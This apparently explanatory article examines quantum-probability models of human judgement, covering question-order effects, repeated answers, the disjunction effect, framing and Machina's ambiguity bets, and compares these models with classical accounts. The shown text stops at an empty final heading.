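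2 sin²δ cos²δ = ½ sin²(2δ)

whatever state they start in. The order effect on A is the change in the share of yes answers when A moves from first to second place. Its size, e, can be at most ½ sin(2δ). The share who change their answer must therefore be at least 2e².

The same limit applies in larger spaces, because any two projections divide a space into separate planes and lines. It also applies to groups of people with different states and axes.

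Among people who answered both questions in the 1997 poll, Al Gore's rating was 9.5 points lower when the question about him came second. A projection model therefore has to predict that at least 2 × 0.095², or about 2 per cent, of people would change their answer about Gore if they were asked again after a question about Clinton. A particular model might predict many more, but because the minimum is so small, the impression that nearly everyone would repeat their answer isn't enough to refute projection models in general. Carelessness alone could easily lead 2 per cent of people to change their answer.

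### The 2017 experiment

Jerome Busemeyer was one of the authors of the 2014 paper. Three years later, Busemeyer and Wang tested its claim on 325 people recruited online. They used 12 pairs of questions that had shown order effects in earlier research, on subjects such as abortion, affirmative action and the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. For one pair, the procedure was as follows:

1. Participants rated their approval of Barack Obama on a slider from 0 to 100 and memorised a three-digit number.
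2. They rated their satisfaction with the country in the same way and memorised another number.
3. They typed in both numbers.
4. They rated Obama again. The question reminded them that they had just thought about the country and asked for their view "AT THIS MOMENT".

The numbers were meant to make it harder for participants to remember their first rating. Participants recalled almost all the numbers, but Busemeyer and Wang acknowledge that participants may have remembered their ratings too.

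Many people moved the slider. Busemeyer and Wang calculated the standard deviation of each person's 12 changes, a measure of their typical size. This averaged about 10 points, but was below 3.5 for a quarter of the participants and above 15 for another quarter.

Busemeyer and Wang also tested a more specific prediction of their rating-scale model, that ratings of A should be less stable when A is only weakly related to B. For each of the 12 pairs of questions, they calculated the correlation between the ratings of A and B, and the correlation between the two ratings of A. Across the pairs, these two measures had a correlation of 0.86, as predicted.

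Random error could produce the same pattern. Suppose that, for every pair of questions A and B, people's true opinions have a correlation of 0.8 and answering B has no effect on A. If 5 per cent of the variation in ratings is random error, the observed correlations are 0.76 between A and B and 0.95 between the two ratings of A. If 20 per cent is error, they fall to 0.64 and 0.80. Both correlations will therefore be lower for pairs of questions that people answer more carelessly or have vaguer opinions about.

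Busemeyer and Wang discuss this alternative, which psychologists call classical test theory, and reply that it makes no prediction about the effect of the question in between. That is true of the theory in general, but it does predict the observed pattern if some pairs have noisier answers than others. They also point out that quantum theory requires a perfect correlation when A comes twice in a row, while classical test theory allows errors there too. They didn't run this condition, because people might recall their answer and the time between the two ratings would be shorter. Even with no question in between, few people are likely to put a slider on exactly the same number twice.

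In 10 of the 12 pairs, B was more closely correlated with the second rating of A than with the first, which is harder to attribute to random error. The second rating seems to have moved towards B, but the final question practically invited people to take B into account. *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models*, which Busemeyer co-wrote, acknowledges that the results are controversial because participants were told to reconsider.

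A better comparison would keep the wording neutral and the delay constant, and vary only the question in between. Some people would be asked a B that shows an order effect with A, and others a B that doesn't. Projection models predict changed answers only in the first group, while random error should change answers in both. This comparison wasn't possible in the 2017 experiment because all 12 of its pairs had shown order effects.

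The experiment also has little bearing on yes-no polls. Even with the strongest disturbance Busemeyer and Wang considered, their model gives only a 10 per cent chance that someone's rating will cross the midpoint. Most of the movement it predicts stays on one side of the scale, and a person who moves from 80 to 70 would still say yes.

Fuyama and colleagues (2025) knew of no other experiment on replicability. They argue that this one can't resolve the projection model's difficulty, which arises wherever order effects and repeated answers occur together. Finding people who change their answers doesn't show that the two never occur together. Participants who barely moved the slider could show both, but the experiment didn't test whether question order affected them.

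### Instruments that store an answer

In 2019, Ozawa and Khrennikov combined the two effects within quantum theory by using instruments that don't project the state onto the answer. In effect, each person has stored answers to A and B. Answering A reports the stored answer to A, then sets the stored answer to B to the opposite of the answer just given. Answering B does the same with A and B swapped.

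Suppose that the stored answers have these shares:

| Stored answer to A | Stored answer to B | Share of people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 40 |
| Yes | No | 30 |
| No | Yes | 20 |
| No | No | 10 |

When A is asked first, 70 per cent of people say yes to A and then no to B, but when B is asked first, only 40 per cent give the same two answers. This is a large order effect, even though the projections for A and B commute. After the first answer, a person's two stored answers are opposites and stay that way, so everyone repeats their answers however often the questions alternate.

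This proved that the combination is possible, but it is a poor model of opinion polls. In the model, a person's two answers always disagree, whereas in the poll on Clinton and Gore they disagreed about 22 per cent of the time. The QQ equality holds only because the model's rate of disagreement is 100 per cent in both question orders.

Ozawa and Khrennikov's 2021 model is more realistic because it mixes three kinds of people. After answering one question, the first kind leaves the stored answer to the other question alone, the second makes it the opposite of the answer just given, and the third makes it the same. Suppose someone of the second kind starts with "no" stored for both questions. Asked A, she says no, and her stored answer to B becomes yes. Asked B, she says yes. Her stored answer to A is already the opposite, so it doesn't change, and she says no when asked A again. The other two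 kinds of people also repeat their first answer, because their stored answers need no further adjustment after the first question.

In quantum form, the model has 12 basic states for the person, each combined with four states for the recorded answers, giving 48 dimensions. The model allows superpositions, but they don't affect the answers. Tull and Ozawa point out that it is equivalent to a classical model, so no experiment on repeated answers could tell the two apart.

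Fuyama and colleagues, including Ozawa and Khrennikov, still see something non-classical in such models. They distinguish questions whose projections don't commute from questions whose effects on the state don't commute. In their view, physics mostly involves the first kind, while the second may be distinctive of human judgement. But they also accept that a classical measurement can change the state and produce order effects, so effects that don't commute are evidence only against Bayesian models.

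With instruments, the QQ equality is no longer guaranteed. It can fail if the two questions affect some people differently. Suppose 10 per cent of people would say yes to whichever question came first, and answering A changes their answer to B, but answering B doesn't change their answer to A. If everyone else's answers stay fixed, the share of people who answer the two questions differently is 10 percentage points higher when A comes first.

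Fuyama and colleagues recommend instruments of this kind for judgements that involve memory and give definite answers. They don't extend this recommendation to simple perception, where people often answer differently when a question is repeated. In one type of experiment, people judge which of two identical patches of light has a faint increase in brightness. Khrennikov and colleagues point out that people can't recognise a display they have seen before, so they can't rely on their earlier answer.

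### Adding a memory to the belief state

*Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision*, by Busemeyer, Ozawa, Emmanuel Pothos and Naotsugu Tsuchiya, compares the 2021 model with two others. The other two both keep the non-commuting projections for first answers and add a record of what the person said.

In Busemeyer's model, some people judge A afresh when they are asked about it again, and others copy their earlier answer. With axes 45 degrees apart, half of those who judge afresh change their answer. If 80 per cent of people copy, then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 90 per cent, give the same answer both times. The model can fit any rate of repetition from 50 to 100 per cent in this example, because the share who copy can take any value.

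In the other model, which the four researchers developed together, everyone repeats their earlier answer to a question if they remember one, and otherwise answers from their belief state. The memory has nine basic states, because each of the two questions can have a remembered yes, a remembered no or no answer yet. Tull and Ozawa's classical model uses the same nine states to make people repeat their answers. The new model is therefore quantum only in the first answer to each question, where the projections still produce order effects and the QQ equality.

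These models differ from the 2021 model in a way researchers might be able to test. If memory and belief are separate, a person can remember agreeing with a statement but now doubt it. In the 2021 model, the stored answer is both the memory and the belief, so this can't happen. Researchers could ask people what they said earlier and, separately, what they think now. A gap between the two would count against the 2021 model, but a classical model with separate stores for memory and belief could also produce it.

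### The Brussels model without the Born rule

Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi give up the Born rule itself. Their general tension-reduction model is the one in which a question is an elastic band stretched between its two answers. Positions on the band run from −1 at no to 1 at yes, and the state drops onto it at a point x. Under the Born rule, the probability of yes would be (1 + x)/2. In the version they fit to polls, the band can break only within a distance ε of a point d. If x lies in that stretch, then:

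P(yes) = ½[1 + (x − d)/ε]

In the model, the question about Clinton has x = 0.112, d = 0.077 and ε = 0.5. These values give 0.535, the share of people who said yes when that question was asked first.

They had already proved that averaging over all the ways a band could break gives the Born rule. They think this is why the rule works so well for single questions asked of many people. The average doesn't necessarily have the same effect when questions are asked in sequence, so they expected the rule to fail for those.

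In the model, answers are replicable because they change the bands as well as the state. Suppose someone says yes to Clinton and then yes to Gore. If that person is asked about Clinton again, the state drops onto the Clinton band at 0.32. A break between that point and the yes end would pull the state to no, so the model makes that stretch unbreakable, and the answer is yes wherever the band breaks.

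The rest of the band can still break, so asking another question can change the first answer. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi imagine asking whether a newly reported scandal has reduced the person's trust in Clinton. A yes may move the state to a point where a break could lead to either answer to the first question. The model can describe both repeated and changed answers, but the modeller has to decide which questions have this effect. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi leave aside why people repeat their answers, whether from a wish to be coherent or a fear of being judged.

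The altered band works as a memory, which complicates the Brussels view that the state belongs to a conceptual entity. After a yes about Gore, the entity is in the state "Gore is honest", whatever the person said about Clinton. The answer about Clinton survives only in the band, which represents the person's way of choosing. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi consider a fuller state, "Gore is honest and Clinton is honest", but it doesn't fit into the three-dimensional sphere they use for two-answer questions. They therefore put the earlier answer in the band, which moves it from the entity to the person.

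## Does considering or judging something change the later choice?

Repeating a question shows the lasting effect of an earlier answer. A pondering context should change the state even before a person answers. Two kinds of experiment are relevant to this prediction. One compares people who know the outcome of an earlier event with people who don't. The other asks only some people for an extra judgement before the later choice.

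### A second bet after an unknown result

Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir reported the best-known example in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty* (1992). They asked 98 people to imagine having just played a bet with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and to say whether they would play it again. Everyone answered three versions of the question, a week or more apart. In the first they had won, in the second they had lost, and in the third they did not know the result. After a win, 69 per cent would play again, and after a loss 59 per cent would, but only 36 per cent would when they did not know the result. The figures were nearly the same, at 69, 57 and 38 per cent, in three separate groups of 71 people who each saw one version.

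This pattern, which the holiday experiment also showed, is called the disjunction effect. Tversky and Shafir attribute it to the reasons people have for their choices. Someone who has won can afford another bet, and someone who has lost can try to win the money back. Someone who doesn't know the result may lack a clear reason to play, and may be reluctant to think through each possibility.

Shafir and Tversky found a similar effect with the prisoner's dilemma in *Thinking through uncertainty*. In this game two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Students played a series of these games, each against a different opponent. They defected in 97 per cent of games when they knew the opponent had defected and in 84 per cent when they knew the opponent had cooperated. When they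 didn't know what the opponent had chosen, they defected in only 63 per cent.

### Which rule do these choices break?

Gelastopoulos and Le Mens (2025), in *The disjunction effect does not violate the Law of Total Probability*, argue that such figures are consistent with the law, although many researchers take them as violations. In their view, these researchers confuse conditioning on a win with telling people they won. Conditioning on a win means looking only at the people who won, whether or not they know it. People who don't know the result can't respond to it, so winners and losers would accept the second bet equally often and the law would hold. The experiment tells people the result, which can change how they choose.

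The group figures need not violate the sure-thing principle either. Suppose half of a group would play again only if they knew they had won, and the other half only if they knew they had lost. Then 50 per cent would accept after a win, 50 per cent after a loss, and nobody when the result is unknown. Nobody would accept both after a win and after a loss, so the principle doesn't require anyone to accept when the result is unknown.

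Gelastopoulos and Le Mens derive a lower limit that does test the principle. If 90 per cent of people would accept after a win and 80 per cent after a loss, at least 70 per cent would accept in both cases. Those people should also accept when they don't know the result. For Tversky and Shafir's bet, the lower limit is 69 + 59 − 100 = 28 per cent, and the observed 36 per cent is above it.

Twenty-six of the 98 people accepted after both known results but refused when the result was unknown, and four did the reverse. About 30 people would have shown one of these two patterns by chance if everyone had answered each version independently, with acceptance probabilities of 0.69 and 0.59 for the known results and 0.36 for the unknown one. Broekaert, Busemeyer and Pothos (2020), in *The Disjunction Effect in two-stage simulated gambles*, similarly argue that one set of three answers can't show that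 a person broke the principle, because each answer is partly a matter of chance. This doesn't explain why acceptance was so much less likely when the result was unknown.

The prisoner's dilemma is stronger evidence against the principle. The limit there is 97 + 84 − 100 = 81 per cent, far above the observed 63. So in at least 18 per cent of cases, players cooperated when they didn't know the opponent's move, although they would have defected had they known it, whichever move it was. Random mistakes could explain this only if they were much more common when the opponent's move was unknown.

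### Possibilities that interfere

In the quantum account, a person who doesn't know the first result is in a superposition of "won" and "lost". *Quantum Circuit Components for Cognitive Decision-Making* describes how these possibilities interfere until the person learns the result. It quotes Jerome Busemeyer and Peter Bruza's summary that "Somehow these two good reasons cancel out to produce no reason at all". If winning and losing have equal weight, the interference term must be −0.28 to lower the acceptance rate from 0.64, the average of the rates after a known win and a known loss, to the observed 0.36.

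This term requires more than a superposition. The quantum model of Broekaert and colleagues has four basic states, which combine "won" or "lost" with "accept" or "refuse". The model represents thinking about the bet as a unitary change that moves amplitude between these states. If amplitude moved only between accepting and refusing, the "won" and "lost" parts would stay at right angles, and their probabilities would add. The model therefore also moves amplitude between "won, accept" and "lost, refuse", and between "won, refuse" and "lost, accept". They interpret this as attention switching between the two results, with the inclination to bet switching at the same time. In this model, pondering changes the state before the person gives any answer.

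Interference has limits, however. Suppose that people go through the same unitary change in all three conditions, and that only their starting state differs. Let r₁ and r₂ be the probabilities of a particular answer after each known result, and let p be the weight of the first result in the superposition. The answer's probability when the result is unknown is then at most

(√(p r₁) + √((1 − p) r₂))² ≤ r₁ + r₂

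For refusing the second bet, the limit is 0.31 + 0.41 = 0.72, and the observed rate of 0.64 is below it. For cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, the limit is 0.03 + 0.16 = 0.19, but the observed rate was 0.37. This simple quantum model therefore can't reproduce the original prisoner's dilemma figures, even if players differ from one another. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens derive the same limit from the sure-thing principle. A modeller could avoid this limit by letting people deliberate differently when they know the opponent's move, but would then need to justify that difference.

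The Brussels group treats "won or lost" as a combined concept, as it did with "passed or failed" in the holiday experiment. In *A Unified Theory of Human Judgements and Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Pisano and Sozzo (2020) add that dislike of uncertainty is one of several contexts that act on this concept and influence the choice.

### Two classical explanations

Nasu and Maruyama (2026), in *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability*, identify a hidden assumption in the usual classical model of the prisoner's dilemma. The model assumes that every player who doesn't know the opponent's choice is certain either that the opponent will defect or that the opponent will cooperate. Nasu and Maruyama add players who are unsure.

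Suppose 10 per cent of players are certain of defection and defect 97 per cent of the time, while another 10 per cent are certain of cooperation and defect 84 per cent of the time. If the unsure 80 per cent defect 56 per cent of the time, the overall rate is:

0.1 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.84 + 0.8 × 0.56 = 0.63

Nasu and Maruyama prove that a model of this kind can match any three rates strictly between 0 and 1. This is possible because the experiments didn't measure how often unsure players defect. The model therefore shows that the figures are compatible with the law of total probability, but it doesn't explain why unsure players cooperate more. It also still allows violations of the sure-thing principle, because a player who would defect against either known move can cooperate when unsure.

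Tversky and Shafir offered an explanation of the betting results based on prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. They proposed that people who know the first result add it to the stakes of the second bet, while people who don't know it leave it out. Suppose a gain of x dollars is worth x^0.65 and a loss of x dollars is worth −x^0.75. The table shows how much better or worse it is to accept the second bet than to refuse it.

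| First bet | Outcome if the person refuses | Possible outcomes if the person accepts | Value of accepting minus refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won | $200 | $400 or $100 | 3.2 |
| Lost | −$100 | $100 or −$200 | 15.0 |
| Unknown and left out | $0 | $200 or −$100 | −0.2 |

A person with these values accepts after a win or a loss but refuses when the result is unknown, and no interference is involved.

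In related experiments, people plan what they will do after each possible result of a first bet, then decide again after seeing the result. The decisions don't always match the plans. The reference-point account attributes the mismatch to people leaving the first result out when they plan, and the quantum account to interference. *Testing the Generalizability of the Priority Heuristic to Two-Stage Decision Making Tasks* cites an earlier comparison of the two that favoured the quantum model.

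### Replications and reversals

Later experiments with the bet gave mixed results, and the table shows several of them. All but the last two rows come from the results collected in *Quantum Phase Stability in Human Cognition*. The last two are derived from the response patterns that Broekaert and colleagues published for the original stakes.

| Experiment | Accept after a win (%) | Accept after a loss (%) | Accept when unknown (%) |
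|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Shafir, all versions together | 71 | 56 | 84 |
| Kühberger and colleagues, original stakes | 60 | 47 | 47 |
| Kühberger and colleagues, a tenth of the stakes | 83 | 70 | 62 |
| Kühberger and colleagues, a tenth of the stakes in real money | 68 | 32 | 38 |
| Lambdin and Burdsal | 64 | 47 | 38 |
| Broekaert and colleagues, known results first | 60 | 73 | 67 |
| Broekaert and colleagues, unknown results first | 58 | 65 | 70 |

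Anton Kühberger and his colleagues found no significant disjunction effect in 2001, with either imaginary or real money. In 2021, Ziano and colleagues repeated two of Tversky and Shafir's problems and confirmed the original finding for the one about paying to learn an uncertain result, but not for the bet. FORRT's *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, an entry in a database of replications, therefore records the outcome as mixed.

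The evidence for the disjunction effect is stronger in the prisoner's dilemma. In *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect*, 72 people defected 80.1 per cent of the time against a known defector, 69.9 per cent against a known cooperator and 64.1 per cent against an unknown opponent. All three differences were significant. Unlike the original figures, these are within the limits set by both the sure-thing principle and the simple quantum model. The study analysed the choices with a classical drift diffusion model, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold for one option.

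The first row of the table is the most direct evidence on whether one judgement changes a later choice. When Tversky and Shafir put the unknown version on the same page as the other two, directly after them, 84 per cent of people accepted instead of 36 per cent. They argue that people noticed they would accept after either result, and so accepted without knowing the result. But these people had just thought through both possibilities and answered questions about them, so we can't separate the effect of thinking from the effect of answering.

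Broekaert and colleagues varied the order of the questions in their main experiment. The 822 people who passed attention checks answered questions about second bets at five stakes, from winning $50 or losing $25 up to winning $400 or losing $200. About half started with the questions where the first bet's result was known, and the others started with those where it was unknown. Everyone also said whether they would take each bet on its own.

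The order mattered for the 429 people who turned down at least one of these single bets, whom the researchers call more risk averse. When the known results came first, these people accepted slightly less often with an unknown result. This is the original effect, but it was only marginally significant (p = 0.045, or 0.062 with a correction for ties). When the unknown results came first, the effect clearly reversed, and they accepted more often with an unknown result than after either a win or a loss (p < 0.001). The other 393 people showed no significant effect of order.

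In the original experiment with 98 people, the version with the unknown result always came last, so its low acceptance rate may partly reflect the earlier questions. Broekaert and colleagues suggest that imagining losses may make cautious people warier of later bets. A classical model can include such a lasting effect, but the effect wouldn't explain why separate groups in 1992, who each saw only one version, gave almost the same figures as the original 98 people.

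Prospect theory also fits the new results poorly. It doesn't predict the reversal. In the example above, it predicts that doubling the stakes makes accepting more attractive after a known win or loss, but Broekaert and colleagues found that people accepted less often as the stakes rose.

### Comparing three models

Broekaert and colleagues fitted three models to these choices, with nine adjustable numbers for each group's 30 acceptance rates. The logistic model calculates the probability of accepting from a weighted average of the utilities after a win and after a loss. The Markov model uses the same four combinations of result and choice as the quantum model, but moves ordinary probability between them instead of amplitude. The table shows how far each model's predictions were from the data, so lower numbers are better.

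| Group | Logistic | Markov | Quantum |
|---|---|---|---|
| More risk averse | 61.00 | 52.77 | 23.23 |
| Less risk averse | 62.15 | 70.96 | 18.96 |
| Total | 123.15 | 123.73 | 42.19 |

The quantum model fits much better with the same number of parameters, but the classical models had little chance of matching it. Both treat the unknown result as a weighted average of a win and a loss, so they can't produce an acceptance rate above or below both the rates for known results. A tougher test would have included a classical model in which imagined losses lower later acceptance more than imagined wins raise it. Nasu and Maruyama cite a more flexible Markov model, by Xin and colleagues, that reproduces the disjunction effect in the prisoner's dilemma.

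The quantum model's advantage is also larger in the less risk-averse group, which showed no significant disjunction effect in either direction. Much of the model's better fit must therefore come from something other than this effect, such as how acceptance changes with the stakes or differs between wins and losses.

### Asking for a judgement or leaving it out

A cleaner test keeps the information the same and changes only whether people make an intermediate judgement. Peter Kvam, Timothy Pleskac, Shuli Yu and Jerome Busemeyer ran such a test in *Interference Effects of Choice on Confidence* (2015). People watched a cloud of moving dots, then either chose its direction or pressed a button they were told to press. Afterwards, they rated how confident they were about the direction. Their confidence was less extreme if they had made a choice.

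Kvam and his colleagues compared a quantum model with a Markov random walk, the kind of classical model Wang and Busemeyer also used for ratings. In the random walk, the choice depends on which side of the scale the evidence is on, and choosing doesn't change the evidence. The confidence ratings therefore obey the law of total probability, so each rating should be as common when people are asked for a choice as when they aren't. In the quantum model, choosing keeps only the part of the state on the chosen side, which removes the interference between the two sides. The quantum model described the data better.

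Gelastopoulos and Le Mens's objection doesn't apply here, because being asked to choose reveals nothing about the dots. But the result rules out only classical models in which choosing doesn't affect the evidence. In Fuyama and colleagues' terms, the choice may be an invasive measurement of an ordinary state. For example, choosing could distract people from the dots that follow, so later evidence adds less to their confidence. Removing the dots when people choose would test this, because there would be no later dots to miss.

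White, Pothos and Busemeyer (2014) ran a similar test with feelings in *Sometimes It Does Hurt to Ask*. People saw a pleasant picture and an unpleasant one, in either order. They always rated the second picture, but rated the first in only one of two conditions. Rating the first picture made an unpleasant second picture seem worse and a pleasant second picture seem better. A quantum model predicted this pattern, and three experiments confirmed it.

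White and his colleagues contrasted their account with Hogarth and Einhorn's classical belief-adjustment model, in which people adjust an opinion as each new item arrives. Another classical explanation is that rating the first picture makes it a standard for judging the second. Someone who has just given a pleasant picture a high number may choose a lower number for the next one to mark the difference, even if it looks no worse. Measuring a response that doesn't use the same scale, such as how long people choose to look at the second picture, could help show whether their feelings changed or only their use of the numbers.

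In one experiment, choosing made confidence less extreme, while in the other, rating made the next rating more extreme. The general idea that judgements disturb the state does not predict either result without a specific model of the task.

### Frames as measurements

Framing can change a choice even when the person has made no earlier choice. Zwirn (2024), in *Quantum Decision Theory*, proposes that a person's preferences can be indeterminate before a choice, and that a frame acts on them like a measurement. His example is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that Dean Pruitt tested. In the usual form, players see a table of payoffs in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets nothing. In the other form, each player chooses between giving the other player 3 and keeping 1. The payoffs are identical, but Pruitt found much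 more cooperation in the second form.

In Zwirn's model, each form of the game projects the player's state onto one of two ways of seeing the game. With the table, players might see it as fun or as having real stakes. With the other form, they might see it as a test of generosity or of intelligence. Zwirn makes "no claim to psychological accuracy" for these labels.

In the plane, let cooperating be the axis at 0 degrees and let the state start at 60 degrees, so the probability of cooperating is 0.25. A frame with axes at 60 and 150 degrees leaves the state where it is. A frame with axes at 15 and 105 degrees moves half of the players to each axis. Players at 15 degrees then cooperate with probability 0.933 and those at 105 degrees with probability 0.067, so the overall rate doubles to 0.5 without the players receiving any new information.

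The model limits how much framing can change cooperation. With a two-dimensional state, if p is the probability of cooperating without a frame, any frame must give a probability between p/2 and p/2 + 0.5. Cooperation rates under two frames can therefore differ by at most 50 percentage points. But nobody can measure p directly, because players must see the game in some form. In the model, players who have seen a frame are an ordinary mixture of two groups, so a classical model with the same groups gives the same rates.

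Zwirn doesn't fit the model to data or test it against other accounts of framing. Prospect theory predicts the direction of some framing effects, since people tend to avoid risks when a problem describes gains and accept them when it describes losses. It predicts little about Pruitt's games, which involve no losses. According to query theory, which Eric Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2007, people construct a preference by asking themselves a series of questions, and the earlier questions bring more reasons to mind. Researchers can test this by having people list their thoughts or by changing the order in which they consider the reasons. Zwirn's model would need a rule for choosing a frame's axes before it could make comparable predictions.

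Zwirn proposes an experiment in which one group answers a question that reveals whether they are altruistic or selfish and then plays the prisoner's dilemma, while another group plays straight away. In his model the rates of cooperation should generally differ, because the question removes the interference between the altruistic and selfish parts of the state. He finds it implausible that a question could change a settled character. But the question could remind people of fairness, or make them want to act consistently with their answer, without changing their character, so a difference between the groups would favour the quantum model only if the model predicted its size.

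### Separating silent pondering from reported judgements

In White's and Kvam's experiments, both groups saw the same pictures or dots and presumably thought about them. The difference between the groups therefore measures the effect of making or reporting a judgement, not of pondering.

The results are also a problem for models in which silent judgements act like spoken ones, such as the quantum account of the Linda problem. If people had silently judged the first picture, asking them to rate it should have made little difference. A defender could reply that people don't judge everything they see, but would then need to say when people do judge silently.

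In studies of the disjunction effect, by contrast, people need not report a judgement before choosing. But the conditions differ in what people know, so any effect of pondering is mixed with the effect of that information.

An experiment could separate these influences by having everyone play one prisoner's dilemma against an unknown opponent who has already moved. Researchers would randomly assign players to four groups, and each group would spend the 30 seconds before choosing in a different way.

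| Group | Task before the choice |
|---|---|
| Filler | Count letters in an unrelated text |
| Open pondering | Imagine each of the opponent's possible moves, without guessing which one it was |
| Silent guess | Decide which move the opponent made, but don't report it |
| Reported guess | Decide which move the opponent made and enter it anonymously |

Players in the first three groups would also press a key, so pressing a key couldn't explain a difference between groups. If only reporting matters, the first three groups should cooperate equally often and the fourth should differ. If a silent guess has the same effect as a reported one, the last two groups should match each other and differ from the filler group. If pondering changes the choice even without a guess, the second group should differ from the first.

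That last result would still allow a simple classical explanation. Players who imagine both moves may notice that defecting pays more in either case. Tversky and Shafir explain the high acceptance rate when all three questions appeared together in a similar way. A quantum model would have to predict the size of the change in advance, using parameters fitted to other games.

Some players in the open-pondering group would probably make a guess anyway. Researchers could ask players whether they had guessed after the choice, so that the question couldn't affect it, but players might not remember accurately. With about 400 people in each group, a comparison of two groups would detect a difference of 10 percentage points about 80 per cent of the time.

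## Bets with unknown odds: is a changed state needed?

Several economic theories explain ambiguity aversion by changing the rule for valuing a bet. In these theories, comparing two bets doesn't change what people believe about the urn. The theories explain Ellsberg's bets easily but have difficulty with other bets that the economist Mark Machina designed in 2009. The Brussels group argues that Machina's bets require a new approach.

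### Three ways to value a bet with unknown odds

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed maxmin expected utility in 1989. In this theory, a person who doesn't know the odds considers a set of possible probabilities, works out the bet's expected utility under each, and takes the lowest result as the bet's value.

For Ellsberg's three-colour urn, the set could include every possible mix of the 60 yellow and black balls. Suppose $100 has a utility of 1 and winning nothing has a utility of 0. Bet f2 pays on black, and there may be no black balls, so its value is 0. Bet f3 pays on red or yellow, and there may be no yellow balls, so its value is 1/3. Bets f1 and f4 have known odds, so their values are 1/3 and 2/3. The person therefore chooses f1 over f2 and f4 over f3, as most people do.

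Choquet expected utility, which Schmeidler also published in 1989, replaces probabilities with weights that need not add up as probabilities do. For example, yellow and black could each have a weight of 1/6, while "yellow or black" still has a weight of 2/3. A bet's value is the utility of its lowest payoff plus a term for each higher payoff. That term is the gain in utility over the next lower payoff, multiplied by the weight of the event that the bet pays at least the higher amount.

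The third theory is smooth ambiguity preferences, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed in 2005. The person assigns a probability to each possible make-up of the urn, works out the expected utility for each, and averages a curved function of the results. The curve makes bad cases count for more than equally large good ones. If the curve is a square root and the urn is equally likely to contain no black balls or no yellow balls, the value of f2 is ½√0 + ½√(2/3) = 0.41.

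| Bet | Maxmin | Choquet | Smooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 (red) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| f2 (black) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| f3 (red or yellow) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| f4 (yellow or black) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

The Choquet column gives "red or yellow" a weight of 1/2. All three theories favour f1 and f4.

### The extreme states are maxmin's worst cases

In Aerts and Sozzo's model, the most ambiguity-averse person faces an urn with no black balls when comparing f1 with f2, and an urn with no yellow balls when comparing f3 with f4. These are the worst cases that maxmin uses for f2 and f3. The values of f1 and f4 don't depend on the state, so the two theories assign the same value to each of the four bets.

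They can also agree in less extreme cases. The states that Aerts and Sozzo fitted to 59 people's choices have 4.2 black balls in the first comparison and 3.8 yellow balls in the second. A maxmin set in which the urn holds at least 4.2 black and 3.8 yellow balls gives the same four values. Every quantum fit of the usual preferences has a maxmin counterpart of this kind.

Maxmin also specifies which probabilities to use, namely the worst ones for the bet in question. Preferring f2 to f1 would then require black to have a probability above 1/3 throughout the set, and preferring f3 to f4 would require the same of yellow. The two probabilities can't both be above 1/3, because they add up to 2/3. Maxmin therefore can't describe the 12 people in that experiment who chose f2 and f3. The Brussels model can, but so can a variant of maxmin that gives some weight to the best case.

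The two theories can make different predictions when several bets have unknown odds, because maxmin uses a separate worst case for each bet, while the Brussels model uses one state for the whole comparison. Suppose people choose between a bet on yellow, a bet on black, and a bet in which a coin toss picks yellow or black for them. If its set includes every possible mix of balls, maxmin gives the first two bets a value of 0. It gives the coin-toss bet a value of 1/3, because the chance of winning that bet is 1/3 whatever the urn contains. But in any single state of the Brussels model, the value of the coin-toss bet is the average of the other two, so it can't be higher than both. If people clearly preferred the coin-toss bet to both of the others, the model would need more than one state for a single comparison.

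### Machina's reflection example

In Machina's reflection example, an urn holds 20 balls. Ten are red or yellow and ten are black or green, both in unknown proportions. The labels f1 to f4 now stand for new bets, with these payoffs in dollars:

| Bet | Red | Yellow | Black | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 0 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| f2 | 0 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| f3 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| f4 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 0 |

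Bets f1 and f2 differ only on yellow and black, and so do f3 and f4. With a single set of probabilities:

W(f1) − W(f2) = W(f3) − W(f4) = [p(Y) − p(B)] × [u(50) − u(25)]

Anyone who prefers f1 to f2 must therefore prefer f3 to f4.

But swapping red with green and yellow with black turns f1 into f4 and f2 into f3. People know the same amount about each half of the urn, which Machina calls informational symmetry, so any reason to prefer f1 to f2 is also a reason to prefer f4 to f3. For example, someone might prefer f1 because it depends on unknown odds only in the red and yellow half, while f2 depends on them in both halves.

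Choquet expected utility rules out this reversal. When f1 is compared with f2, everything cancels except the weights of yellow and black, so f1 is better only if yellow has more weight than black. The same condition makes f3 better than f4. Someone who treats the two halves alike must therefore be indifferent in both comparisons.

Maxmin can't produce the choice of f1 and f4 either, whatever set of probabilities it uses. Let u(0) be 0, and write y and b for the lowest probabilities of yellow and black in the set. Then:

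V(f1) = ½u(25) + y u(50)

V(f2) ≥ ½u(25) + y u(25) + b[u(50) − u(25)]

Preferring f1 to f2 requires y to be greater than b. Similarly, preferring f4 to f3 requires b to be greater than y.

Smooth preferences also do not easily explain this choice. If the person holds the same beliefs about the two halves and the curve penalises bad cases, f2 and f3 are at least as good as f1 and f4, because they spread the uncertainty over both halves.

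In 2010, Olivier L'Haridon and Laetitia Placido offered the bets to 94 students. Aerts and Sozzo report that 44 chose f1 and f4, and 24 chose f2 and f3, so 68 reversed their preference. In a second version, f1 and f2 paid $50 on red and $75 on green, while f3 and f4 paid $75 on red and $50 on green. The payoffs on yellow and black stayed the same. In this version 80 students reversed, 47 of them by choosing f1 and f4. If students had chosen at random, about half, or 47, would have reversed in each version.

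### A quantum fit of the reversal

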